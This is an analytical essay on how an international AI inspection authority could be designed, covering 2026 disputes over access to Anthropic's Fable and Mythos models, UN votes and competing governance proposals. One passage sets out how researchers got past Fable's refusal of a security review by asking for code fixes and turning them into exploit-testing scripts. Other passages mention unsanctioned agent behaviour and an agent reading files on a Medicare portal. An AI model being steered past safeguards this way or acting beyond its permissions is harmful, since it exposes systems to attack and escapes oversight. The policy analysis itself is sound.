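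The authority could reveal even less by reporting only whether a model passed. A narrow question can make an inquiry acceptable to a suspicious government. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, the head of the UN's 2013 inquiry in Syria writes that his main task was to investigate whether anyone had used chemical weapons, "not to find a perpetrator". Syria was one of the states that had requested the inquiry.

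A pass doesn't show how close the model came to failing. If the limit on a test of dangerous skills is 50, models that score 49 and 5 both pass, though the next model from the developer that scored 49 may well fail. Pass-or-fail answers also protect secrets less than they seem to if inspectors can ask repeatedly. Inspectors could ask whether the score is above 50, then above 75 or 25, and so on, and identify any whole number from 0 to 100 in seven questions, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^7 = 128 possibilities. The treaty would have to limit the number of questions or, perhaps better, have the authority report scores in a few broad bands.

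Staff would need security clearance before they saw the most sensitive material. Background checks might catch someone with debts or ties to a rival company, but they are less likely to expose a trained spy. An international body can't easily run these checks itself, so it would depend on governments, and a home state could keep out a critical inspector by refusing clearance. The OPCW's ban on inspectors from either country involved avoids some of these conflicts. In AI, the same rule would deprive a team examining an American developer at China's request of both American and Chinese engineers. A ban on joining a competing developer for a year or two after leaving the authority would protect training methods with less loss of expertise, though it might put off some good applicants.

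Penalties for leaks are hard to arrange because international officials usually have immunity from national courts. The chemical weapons treaty addresses this in its confidentiality annex, which has the same legal force as the treaty's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The head of the OPCW can waive the immunity of a staff member who commits a serious breach, but the organisation is not liable for the leak. A developer whose training methods reached a rival would want compensation, so an AI treaty might need a fund or insurance to pay it.

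Heavy penalties could also make inspectors afraid to write down what they find or to warn anyone outside. Most confidentiality rules would treat an unpatched flaw, such as the one in the Medicare portal, as secret. The treaty should let inspectors warn the victim of an attack immediately, without the developer's consent.

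## Why governments withhold information and resist an authority

Confidentiality rules are useful only if governments are willing to share information. In 2026 the United States restricted its allies' access to American models twice, first by cutting off foreign users and then by asking developers to keep new models from British testers. It lifted both restrictions within weeks, but they are still the best evidence of how a developer's home government behaves when it is worried about a model and no treaty applies.

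### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a research paper about a way around Fable's safeguards. Before the government acted, Anthropic showed the paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and asked for her assessment. According to her account, quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused when they asked for a security review. They then asked the models to fix the code and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the fixes.

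A script that tests whether a fix works may also show an attacker how to break into a system that lacks the fix. Moussouris replied that the requests were defensive, so Anthropic could not block them without making the models worse at repairing software.

The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* In an open letter, 42 security specialists asked the Commerce Department to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including the Chinese Kimi 2.7, had comparable abilities, and that the shutdown took the best tools away from defenders.

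Other governments had no way to judge who was right. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and Anthropic had chosen her. An authority with a right to see the paper could at least have told its members whether the flaw justified the shutdown.

The episode alarmed some of America's closest allies. In July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. In its *Submission* to a parliamentary inquiry, the Australian Academy of Science noted that this interruption was brief but that nobody could predict how long the next one would last. Both wanted their governments to build more AI capability at home.

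### Britain loses its early look

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. AISI did not receive it for testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

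AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. Mint quotes his defence that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Such tests can show the general level of AI, but a test of Astra can't show how Mythos 5.1 behaves, and Anthropic had relaxed some of Mythos 5.1's safeguards.

Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the White House's policy was to review every new frontier model and secure US systems before sharing the model with partners. If so, AISI may simply have tested Astra after an American review.

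It isn't certain that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request. The company said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Americans had made the request, but the government publicly played it down and said the two countries were working closely together. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was at the UN General Assembly that week to propose a leading role for AISI in global AI safety.

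Britain had no law to fall back on. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack and what duties to report incidents existed. Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Britain could make testing a condition of sale, as the EU could, but that would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations.

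The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had dropped its request. A Reuters report in the Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, described this as a softer American stance and noted that Trump's new AI task force had just told developers to report security incidents. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced it the next day. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. But he was confident that AISI could test the latest generation of models.

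Britain has since tried to turn AISI's work into an international agreement. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AISI believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. AISI wrote to him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, under Britain's presidency. Under it, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage the risks. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

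Expertise and money did not protect Britain's access. The Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, published by WSOC-TV, puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. Neither Anthropic nor the US government had to give notice or a reason, and Britain had no right of appeal.

Britain recovered its access through ministers, with some help from the King. Narayan credited the King's recent summit with bringing ministers and executives together. A smaller country might not get the same attention. The reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, so AISI has lost the chance to examine the model before release, though it can still examine it now if it gets access.

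### What Washington and Beijing say about oversight

The American position on international control has barely changed in a year. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 23 September he told the Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", using the Trump administration's new name for AI.

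CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the administration's reasons. In its AI Action Plan, the administration complained that international efforts tend to favour burdensome rules and cultural agendas that conflict with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly influences these efforts. The administration would rather set standards by exporting American technology.

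MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios said the United States supports international dialogue. He also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. His government would probably see even a modest right to information as the start of that drift, although a body that only received information would not obviously be the "global regulator" he objected to.

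China's statements are much friendlier to the UN. At the September meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". He also said technology giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight, according to RTTNews' *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (2026). On 24 November he called the UN the main channel for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

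Neither speech, as reported, offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese developers. "Regulation by law" could mean regulation by Chinese law. In November Fu also opposed the use of technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. He was apparently criticising the United States, but a Chinese official could use the same words to keep inspectors out of a Beijing laboratory. China's support for a UN role is therefore weak evidence of how much it would disclose. Neither China nor the United States signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that 22 leaders endorsed in September.

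The two governments have nevertheless agreed to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls this a "narrow" deal. The American announcement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese one calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but it isn't clear what, if anything, the two governments have told each other since.

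In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They did so long before either accepted the other's inspectors at a missile factory. The United States and China could likewise start by notifying each other of AI incidents, but a government can report only what it knows. The American government could not have warned China about an intrusion that OpenAI had not yet found in its own logs. Countries outside a US-China agreement, such as Australia, would hear nothing unless Washington or Beijing decided to tell them.

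### The November vote at the UN

The UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian accounts give 42 abstentions. The vote could be read as a test of support for an international authority. EconoTimes dates it to 25 November, but its article appeared at about 5 a.m. New York time that day, so the Russian mission's date of 24 November is probably right.

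The draft, on AI and development, would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and support two existing UN projects, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, adds that the text opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI and calls for wider access for developing nations. None of these accounts mentions a duty on developers to report or a right to inspect them.

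Brazil, China, Egypt and India were among those in favour of Russia's resolution on AI regulation, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it tried to influence another UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but wanted the UN to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue.

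The votes are a poor guide to which governments would accept an authority. Canada, Australia and Norway opposed the Russian draft, although their prime ministers had signed the September call, which asks UN members to explore an international institution that could help verify safety. Russia wants the UN to have a central role in civilian AI but sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

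The vote suggests that the UN would be a difficult place to negotiate an inspection treaty. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly created the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025. Fifteen months later, its members could not agree on a text to support them. The full Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in December.

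### Losing a lead and leaking secrets

Trump has said that he does not want the United States to lose its lead in AI. He told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins in AI wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. A government that thinks this way will hesitate to describe its companies' best models to a body with Chinese members. The security specialists who opposed the June controls believed that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. If they are right, a few important details about training could help a Chinese company considerably.

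An authority could respond by holding back information about methods for a year, while passing on warnings about incidents and dangerous abilities at once. A rival that is six months behind gains little from learning how an American company trained a model a year ago. The two kinds of information sometimes overlap, because rivals can learn from a warning that a new ability is possible, though not how to achieve it.

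Fear of losing the race explains the AISI dispute less well. Britain isn't the rival Trump was talking about, and a safety test doesn't reveal how to build the model. The official said the United States wanted time to secure its own systems first. That is closer to a fear of leaks, although none of the quoted officials accused AISI of leaking anything.

A treaty could accommodate this reason by giving the home state a first look for a limited time, after which the authority's right to test would apply automatically. Executive Order 14409 already lets the US government have a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The EU Code recommends at least 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days, for an outside evaluation. If the authority started only after the full US review, the developer would have to wait 58 days before release. If it started halfway through, the wait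 would be 43 days, only 13 more than for the US review alone. Anthropic said on 30 November that it was delaying the next stage of development of its latest model by six weeks to improve its safety, so a further 13 days may not be impossible.

Letting the home state see a model first is harder to justify if that state also keeps the fixes to itself. British and American hospitals run much of the same software. If an American test finds a flaw and only American systems get the fix, British hospitals stay exposed until somebody tells them. The treaty should let the home state see the model first but require it to share warnings and fixes with every member at the same time, as soon as this is safe.

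### Whether the other side would disclose as much

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named distrust as the main obstacle when he proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September. Each government can suspect that its rival would hide something while it told the truth itself. American officials have a reason to suspect this of China, since the specialists' open letter suggests that China probably has unpublished capabilities. Chinese officials could point out that the US government will not publish its rules for testing covered models.

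Repeated small exchanges can make honesty worthwhile. In a simple model with invented numbers, two governments trade incident reports in rounds. Receiving a report is worth 10 units, and disclosing one costs 4. An honest government gains 6 units in each round. A government that sends nothing gains 10, but the other side then stops. Let q be the chance that politics allows another round. Honesty pays if

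6 ÷ (1 − q) ≥ 10, so q ≥ 0.4

If the two governments traded everything at once, there would be no next round to lose (q = 0), and each would do better to cheat.

This result assumes that the other side always notices. Suppose it notices a missing report only a fifth of the time. A cheat then has a good chance of receiving several reports before anyone catches it, and honesty pays only if

6 ÷ (1 − q) ≥ 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8q), so q ≥ 0.77

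Balakrishnan wants to begin with comparable test methods and reports of incidents that cross borders. The model is crude, but it explains why this is sensible. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese server, China may well find out for itself and can then check whether the United States reported it. China would have much more trouble noticing a missing report about a model that never left an American laboratory. Exchanges about internal models therefore need inspection, or some other way to catch omissions, much earlier than exchanges about incidents.

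The chance of another round also matters. The US government changed its position on AISI at least once in six weeks, with an ally. A long notice period for withdrawing from an agreement would make the next round more certain, although a determined government could still leave.

### Elected governments and foreign inspectors

Kratsios also made a democratic argument to the Security Council. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he urged other countries to do the same. American voters can remove a president or a member of Congress whose AI policy they dislike, but they would have no such power over the head of an international authority.

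The argument is strong against a body that could halt a training run in California. It is weaker against one that only received information under a law Congress had passed, since Congress could repeal that law. Trump's own view of oversight weakens the argument further. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and so far most of the representatives who have passed laws on frontier developers are state legislators.

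People outside the United States have a democratic complaint too. Australians did not elect the government that oversees OpenAI, but OpenAI's agent read files on their Medicare portal. Sam Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, argues that responsibility can't rest only with the countries that build frontier models, because other countries use these systems in public services without a say in how companies build or release them. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration supporting Singapore's proposal.

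An authority could meet part of the American objection by leaving decisions to national governments and answering questions from their legislatures. Each parliament could receive an annual report on what the authority had requested from developers in its country and whether the developers had complied. A treaty could also expire after perhaps ten years unless its members renewed it. These measures would not satisfy a government that objects to any foreign inspector on its soil. China's objection is also about sovereignty rather than elections, so parliamentary oversight would do little to address it.

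### Commercial interest

Governments also want to help their companies. The American plan to spread US technology, standards and models around the world gives the US government a reason to resist any foreign body whose findings might deter customers. Companies also have reasons to be wary of testers. Anthropic left AISI out of its Mythos 5.1 tests shortly after the institute described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Nobody has shown that the two events are connected, but a voluntary system lets a developer drop an evaluator after an embarrassing result.

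Withholding has commercial costs too. During the June shutdown, Anthropic could not offer Mythos or Fable to any customer, which gave British MPs and Australian scientists an argument for spending public money on alternatives. A bank in Sydney that depends on an American model has to consider whether the US government might shut it off again. Fu complained in his September speech about countries being pushed to choose American technology over Chinese, and each interruption makes the Chinese alternative easier to sell.

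An authority could offer developers something in return for access. If every member accepted its evaluation, one examination would be enough for all their markets. The members would first have to agree to recognise one another's results, which Biometric Update lists among the questions a convention would leave open. Members could also promise not to cut off access to an evaluated model without giving notice and a reason, except in an emergency. That promise would matter most to customers abroad, but it would limit the home state's freedom, so the United States would probably resist it.

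Many of the governments that backed the Russian draft care more about access to AI than about inspecting the companies that build it. Cuba asked that developing countries have a meaningful role in creating and using the technology, as well as in setting the rules. Those governments have little reason to pay for an authority that only sends inspectors to American and Chinese laboratories. A treaty that also gave them computing time, trained staff or affordable use of evaluated models would cost more but would be more likely to get their votes.

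## Who would control, fund and staff the authority

In 2026 companies, scientists and governments proposed at least six international bodies or frameworks for AI, most of which were much clearer about what the body would do than about who would run it. Affordable computing time might win poorer countries' votes for a treaty, but it would not give them a say in which developers the authority examines or who reads the results.

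### The bodies proposed in 2026

OpenAI's idea changed over the year. On 13 May, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told reporters that OpenAI would support a US-led global body that included China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared it to the IAEA and suggested forming it by linking CAISI with other countries' safety institutes. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) asked the US government to make CAISI its main institution for frontier safety. CAISI, an office of the US Commerce Department, would then probably be at the centre of the international network too.

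On 8 June, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that an international organization should coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. They did not specify its members, voting rules or funding. Semafor noted that OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public at about the same time.

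In July Altman described a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, assess risks and make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Access to the technology would be a strong reason to join, but whoever leads the forum could decide which countries get it. By September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, was calling for "compatible international approaches" instead of a single organization. That month Altman wrote that no single country or laboratory should accumulate outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. That principle is hard to reconcile with a forum led by one country.

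Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He wants the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. Developers would provide most of its funding. At first they would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

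TechCentral describes the board of this body as "majority-independent", but Hassabis himself wrote only that it would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. A board with two independent experts and a dozen company executives would fit his description but not TechCentral's.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Amodei would prefer a federal agency, like the US aviation regulator, with the power from the start to block a model's release. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that he, Altman and Hassabis all want the United States to set the terms. Two weeks later, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

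China took a different course and backed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to establish it as an independent intergovernmental body. Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and ten African countries. It is outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. WAICO aims to widen access to AI and promote its safety, but none of the published accounts mentions a right to inspect developers or demand reports from them.

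Norway and Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appeared on 21 September. Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and did not include the leaders of Britain or France. Other leaders can still sign. In the text on the Finnish president's website, the signatories ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". "Enable verification" could mean that the institution would send its own inspectors, or only that it would help national institutes compare results.

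Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the Call two months after his country helped found WAICO. At WAICO's launch, he said it could become a leading institution for shaping global AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Governments have good reason to join more than one body when they are unsure which will matter.

On 13 October, 463 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a narrower proposal. They want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from outside networks by default. An international body would standardise safer ways to connect such models and keep a registry of containment failures. Developers would have to report these failures, and the public would eventually see the reports, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.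 This reporting requirement is the clearest information right in any of the 2026 proposals, though it covers only containment failures. The scientists recommend consulting governments and experts but don't specify who would appoint the body's leaders.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they called some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If the failures were avoidable, that is also a reason to make companies report them.

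At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would include common tests, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models. The summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules, as Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* explains. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and said he would urge his successor to take up the subject.

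The summit also brought support for a related text, the Paris Call for AI Security. French President Emmanuel Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He wanted to make market access conditional on agreement with its principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Britain's prime minister proposed the Manchester Compact a week later.

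| Proposal | Members | Who would decide | Who would pay | What it could learn from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's global body (May) | US-led, with China as a member | Not specified | Not specified | Perhaps what national institutes learn |
| Standards body of Hassabis (July) | The United States at first | A board that includes independent experts | Mostly frontier developers | Models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first |
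| WAICO (July) | 29 founding states, including China | Not in published accounts | Not in published accounts | Nothing reported |
| Call for Control (September) | UN members | Not specified | Not specified | Whatever "verification" turns out to require |
| Scientists' letter (October) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Containment failures |
| Guterres's framework (November) | All UN members | "Independent" oversight, without details | Not specified | Basic transparency and independent evaluations |

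### A club or all countries

An authority can get information much more easily if its members include the countries where developers are based. Of the ideas in the table, only OpenAI's first one named both the United States and China as members. Hassabis would apply his standards to frontier models from any country, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek submit their models. The body could keep those developers out of the US market, but that would be a weak threat against a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

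A small club can also keep secrets better. Suppose each member government lets three officials read confidential files, and each official has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year. With two members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 6%

The probability would be about 58% with WAICO's 29 members and close to 100% with all 193 UN members. These numbers are invented, but they show why a universal body could not send its files to every member.

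Outsiders may not accept a club's findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. African governments would have no seat on the board Hassabis describes, although it would influence which models reach their markets. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at the November summit that small states often have no chance to shape the rules that affect them.

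Universal talks have their own problem, because many participants start with little experience or capacity. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, 111 of the countries present had never taken part in such discussions, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. A UN envoy said that rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A warning from the authority would therefore be of little use to many members unless they had help acting on it. Guterres has proposed a fund to provide that help.

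One way to combine the two is to start with a club and let it expand. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. It still has only about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards through the Task Force or its regional partners. This approach has spread rules well, but most of those jurisdictions had little part in writing them.

Another option is to admit every country but limit who sees confidential files, through the tiered access described earlier. All members would still receive warnings and vote on the general standards. That seems the best arrangement for an AI authority, as long as ordinary members can also ask for an examination of a model, get a reasoned answer and challenge a finding that concerns them.

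### What 99 verification mechanisms show

Past arms control agreements offer some evidence on how the number of members affects who inspects. Chennery and colleagues used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to sort 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements between 1959 and 2015 by the kind of inspector. In a "party-on-party" mechanism, the members inspect each other with their own staff. In the other mechanisms, the inspectors belong to a body that the treaty created or to an existing outside organization.

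The percentages correspond to fairly small numbers of mechanisms:

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 of 61 (95%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| A body the treaty created | 3 of 61 for both kinds of body together (5%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| An existing outside body | See above | 8 of 38 (21%) |

Multilateral agreements used institutional inspectors 47% of the time, compared with 5% for bilateral ones. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by a second team that worked with the same data (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), explains that two countries can manage mutual inspections but hundreds cannot. The number of pairs among n members is n(n − 1)/2, so WAICO's 29 members make 406 pairs and the UN's 193 make 18,528. A shared inspectorate avoids these separate arrangements, and its findings are harder to dismiss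 as politically motivated.

The data also suggest that the two kinds of inspector do different work. Institutional inspectors had access to wider areas and used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often, while national inspectors more often examined particular items in depth. However, all ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of surveillance are in bilateral agreements, so a broad AI treaty that protected such surveillance would be new.

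The database doesn't establish whether a wider membership makes inspection stronger or weaker. It records what treaties allow, but not how many violations inspectors found. The count gives each mechanism equal weight, whether it lets inspectors look at one missile tube or a whole industry. The database also includes only agreements that states concluded, so it leaves out talks that ended over a demand for inspection.

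The mechanisms aren't independent of one another either, because an agreement has about three on average. If one multilateral treaty accounted for five of the 20 party-on-party mechanisms, leaving it out would cut their share from 53% to 45%. The superpowers that inspected each other's arsenals under bilateral treaties also differed from most members of multilateral treaties in many ways besides number.

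Both analyses came out of a research sprint in April 2026, but they differ on some basics. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties instead of 31, and they recommend a new multilateral inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee laboratories, and prepare an international body for later. The data are compatible with both plans, though nearly half of the multilateral mechanisms used a shared inspectorate, which makes it a normal choice for a treaty with many members.

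### Votes and vetoes

The voting rules would determine whether the United States or China could stop an inspection. On the IAEA's Board, each of the 35 members has one vote and none has a veto. In September, China and Russia voted against reporting Iran to the UN Security Council and lost, but either can veto any action against Iran in the Security Council. States have accepted equal votes on how to interpret inspectors' findings, while the great powers have kept vetoes over the response. The Board's voting rules would therefore suit an authority that only collects and reports information.

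The two countries with most of the frontier developers might still refuse to join on those terms, because countries with no developers could outvote them. Weighted votes are the usual compromise. In the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mainly on a country's financial contribution. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone.

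Suppose an AI authority with 60 members weighted votes by each country's share of frontier computing power, giving the United States 60 points, China 25 and the other 58 members 15 in total. If decisions needed only a majority of the points, the United States could make them alone. If they also needed a majority of members, the United States would need other members' support but could still block any decision, because all the other members together would have only 40 points.

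A cap changes this. If no country may have more than 30 points, the total is

30 + 25 + 15 = 70

and a majority needs more than 35. The 58 smaller members could then win with American support (45 points) or Chinese support (40), but not without either (15). The United States and China together have 55 points but are only two of the 60 members. Neither country could block a decision alone, although both together could. The figures are invented, and American negotiators would probably resist the cap. But this rule gives both powers more influence than equal votes would, without giving either one a veto.

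What happens when members disagree matters as much as how their votes are weighted. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it. Under the superintelligence agreement that researchers drafted, the United States and China would both have to consent to an inspection, so a disagreement between them would block it.

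Andersson Sundén and colleagues would take some decisions about inspections away from governments. In their design, unusual computing data, such as unexplained power use, would automatically trigger an inspection. They note that states have not used formal challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful protector. Somebody would still have to define "unusual", and a high enough threshold would exempt almost everyone. The council could set the thresholds once a year, before its members know whose data centre will cross them.

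### FINRA and industry money

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by fees from its member brokerage firms. It writes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and licenses professionals, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body for AI, also under the SEC. The legal reason for choosing the SEC is that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organization and oversee it, according to Fortune (2026).

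The comparison leaves out the FINRA power that would be most useful here, which is to demand documents and testimony from its members and expel those who refuse. Expulsion can end a firm's business because almost every firm that trades securities for the American public has to belong. Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary submissions, so in its early years it would be funded like FINRA but lack its information rights. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, has argued that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard", according to TechCentral.

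The obvious danger of industry funding is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Council on Foreign Relations draws a comparison with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the products they wanted to sell. FINRA tries to prevent this by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

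Developers can also influence the authority through their expertise. Hassabis discussed his plan with almost every major laboratory before he published it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. He also expects the laboratories to help develop the first tests. This is defensible, since they employ most of the people who know how to write such tests and he wants the body to create its own secret ones later. Until then, the developers would know a good deal about the tests their models had to pass.

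If the leading companies controlled the body that coordinated a slowdown, they could use safety as a reason to hold back a new competitor. Independent members should decide on any slowdown, and companies that would benefit from the decision should have no vote.

Other critics worry more about government control. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) writes that every US federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since a Supreme Court ruling in June. He says that by September the Treasury wanted an AI version of FINRA to report to a Treasury official. Public members on such a board would do little to reassure a government in Europe or Africa if the president could dismiss the official above them.

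Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, suggests copying the way international accounting standards are set instead. The profession's own bodies began writing these standards in 1973, and for decades the committee responsible was a kind of club. In 2001 reformers separated the board from the industry that funded it. Its members became full-time, gave up their posts at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The United States has its own board of the same type.

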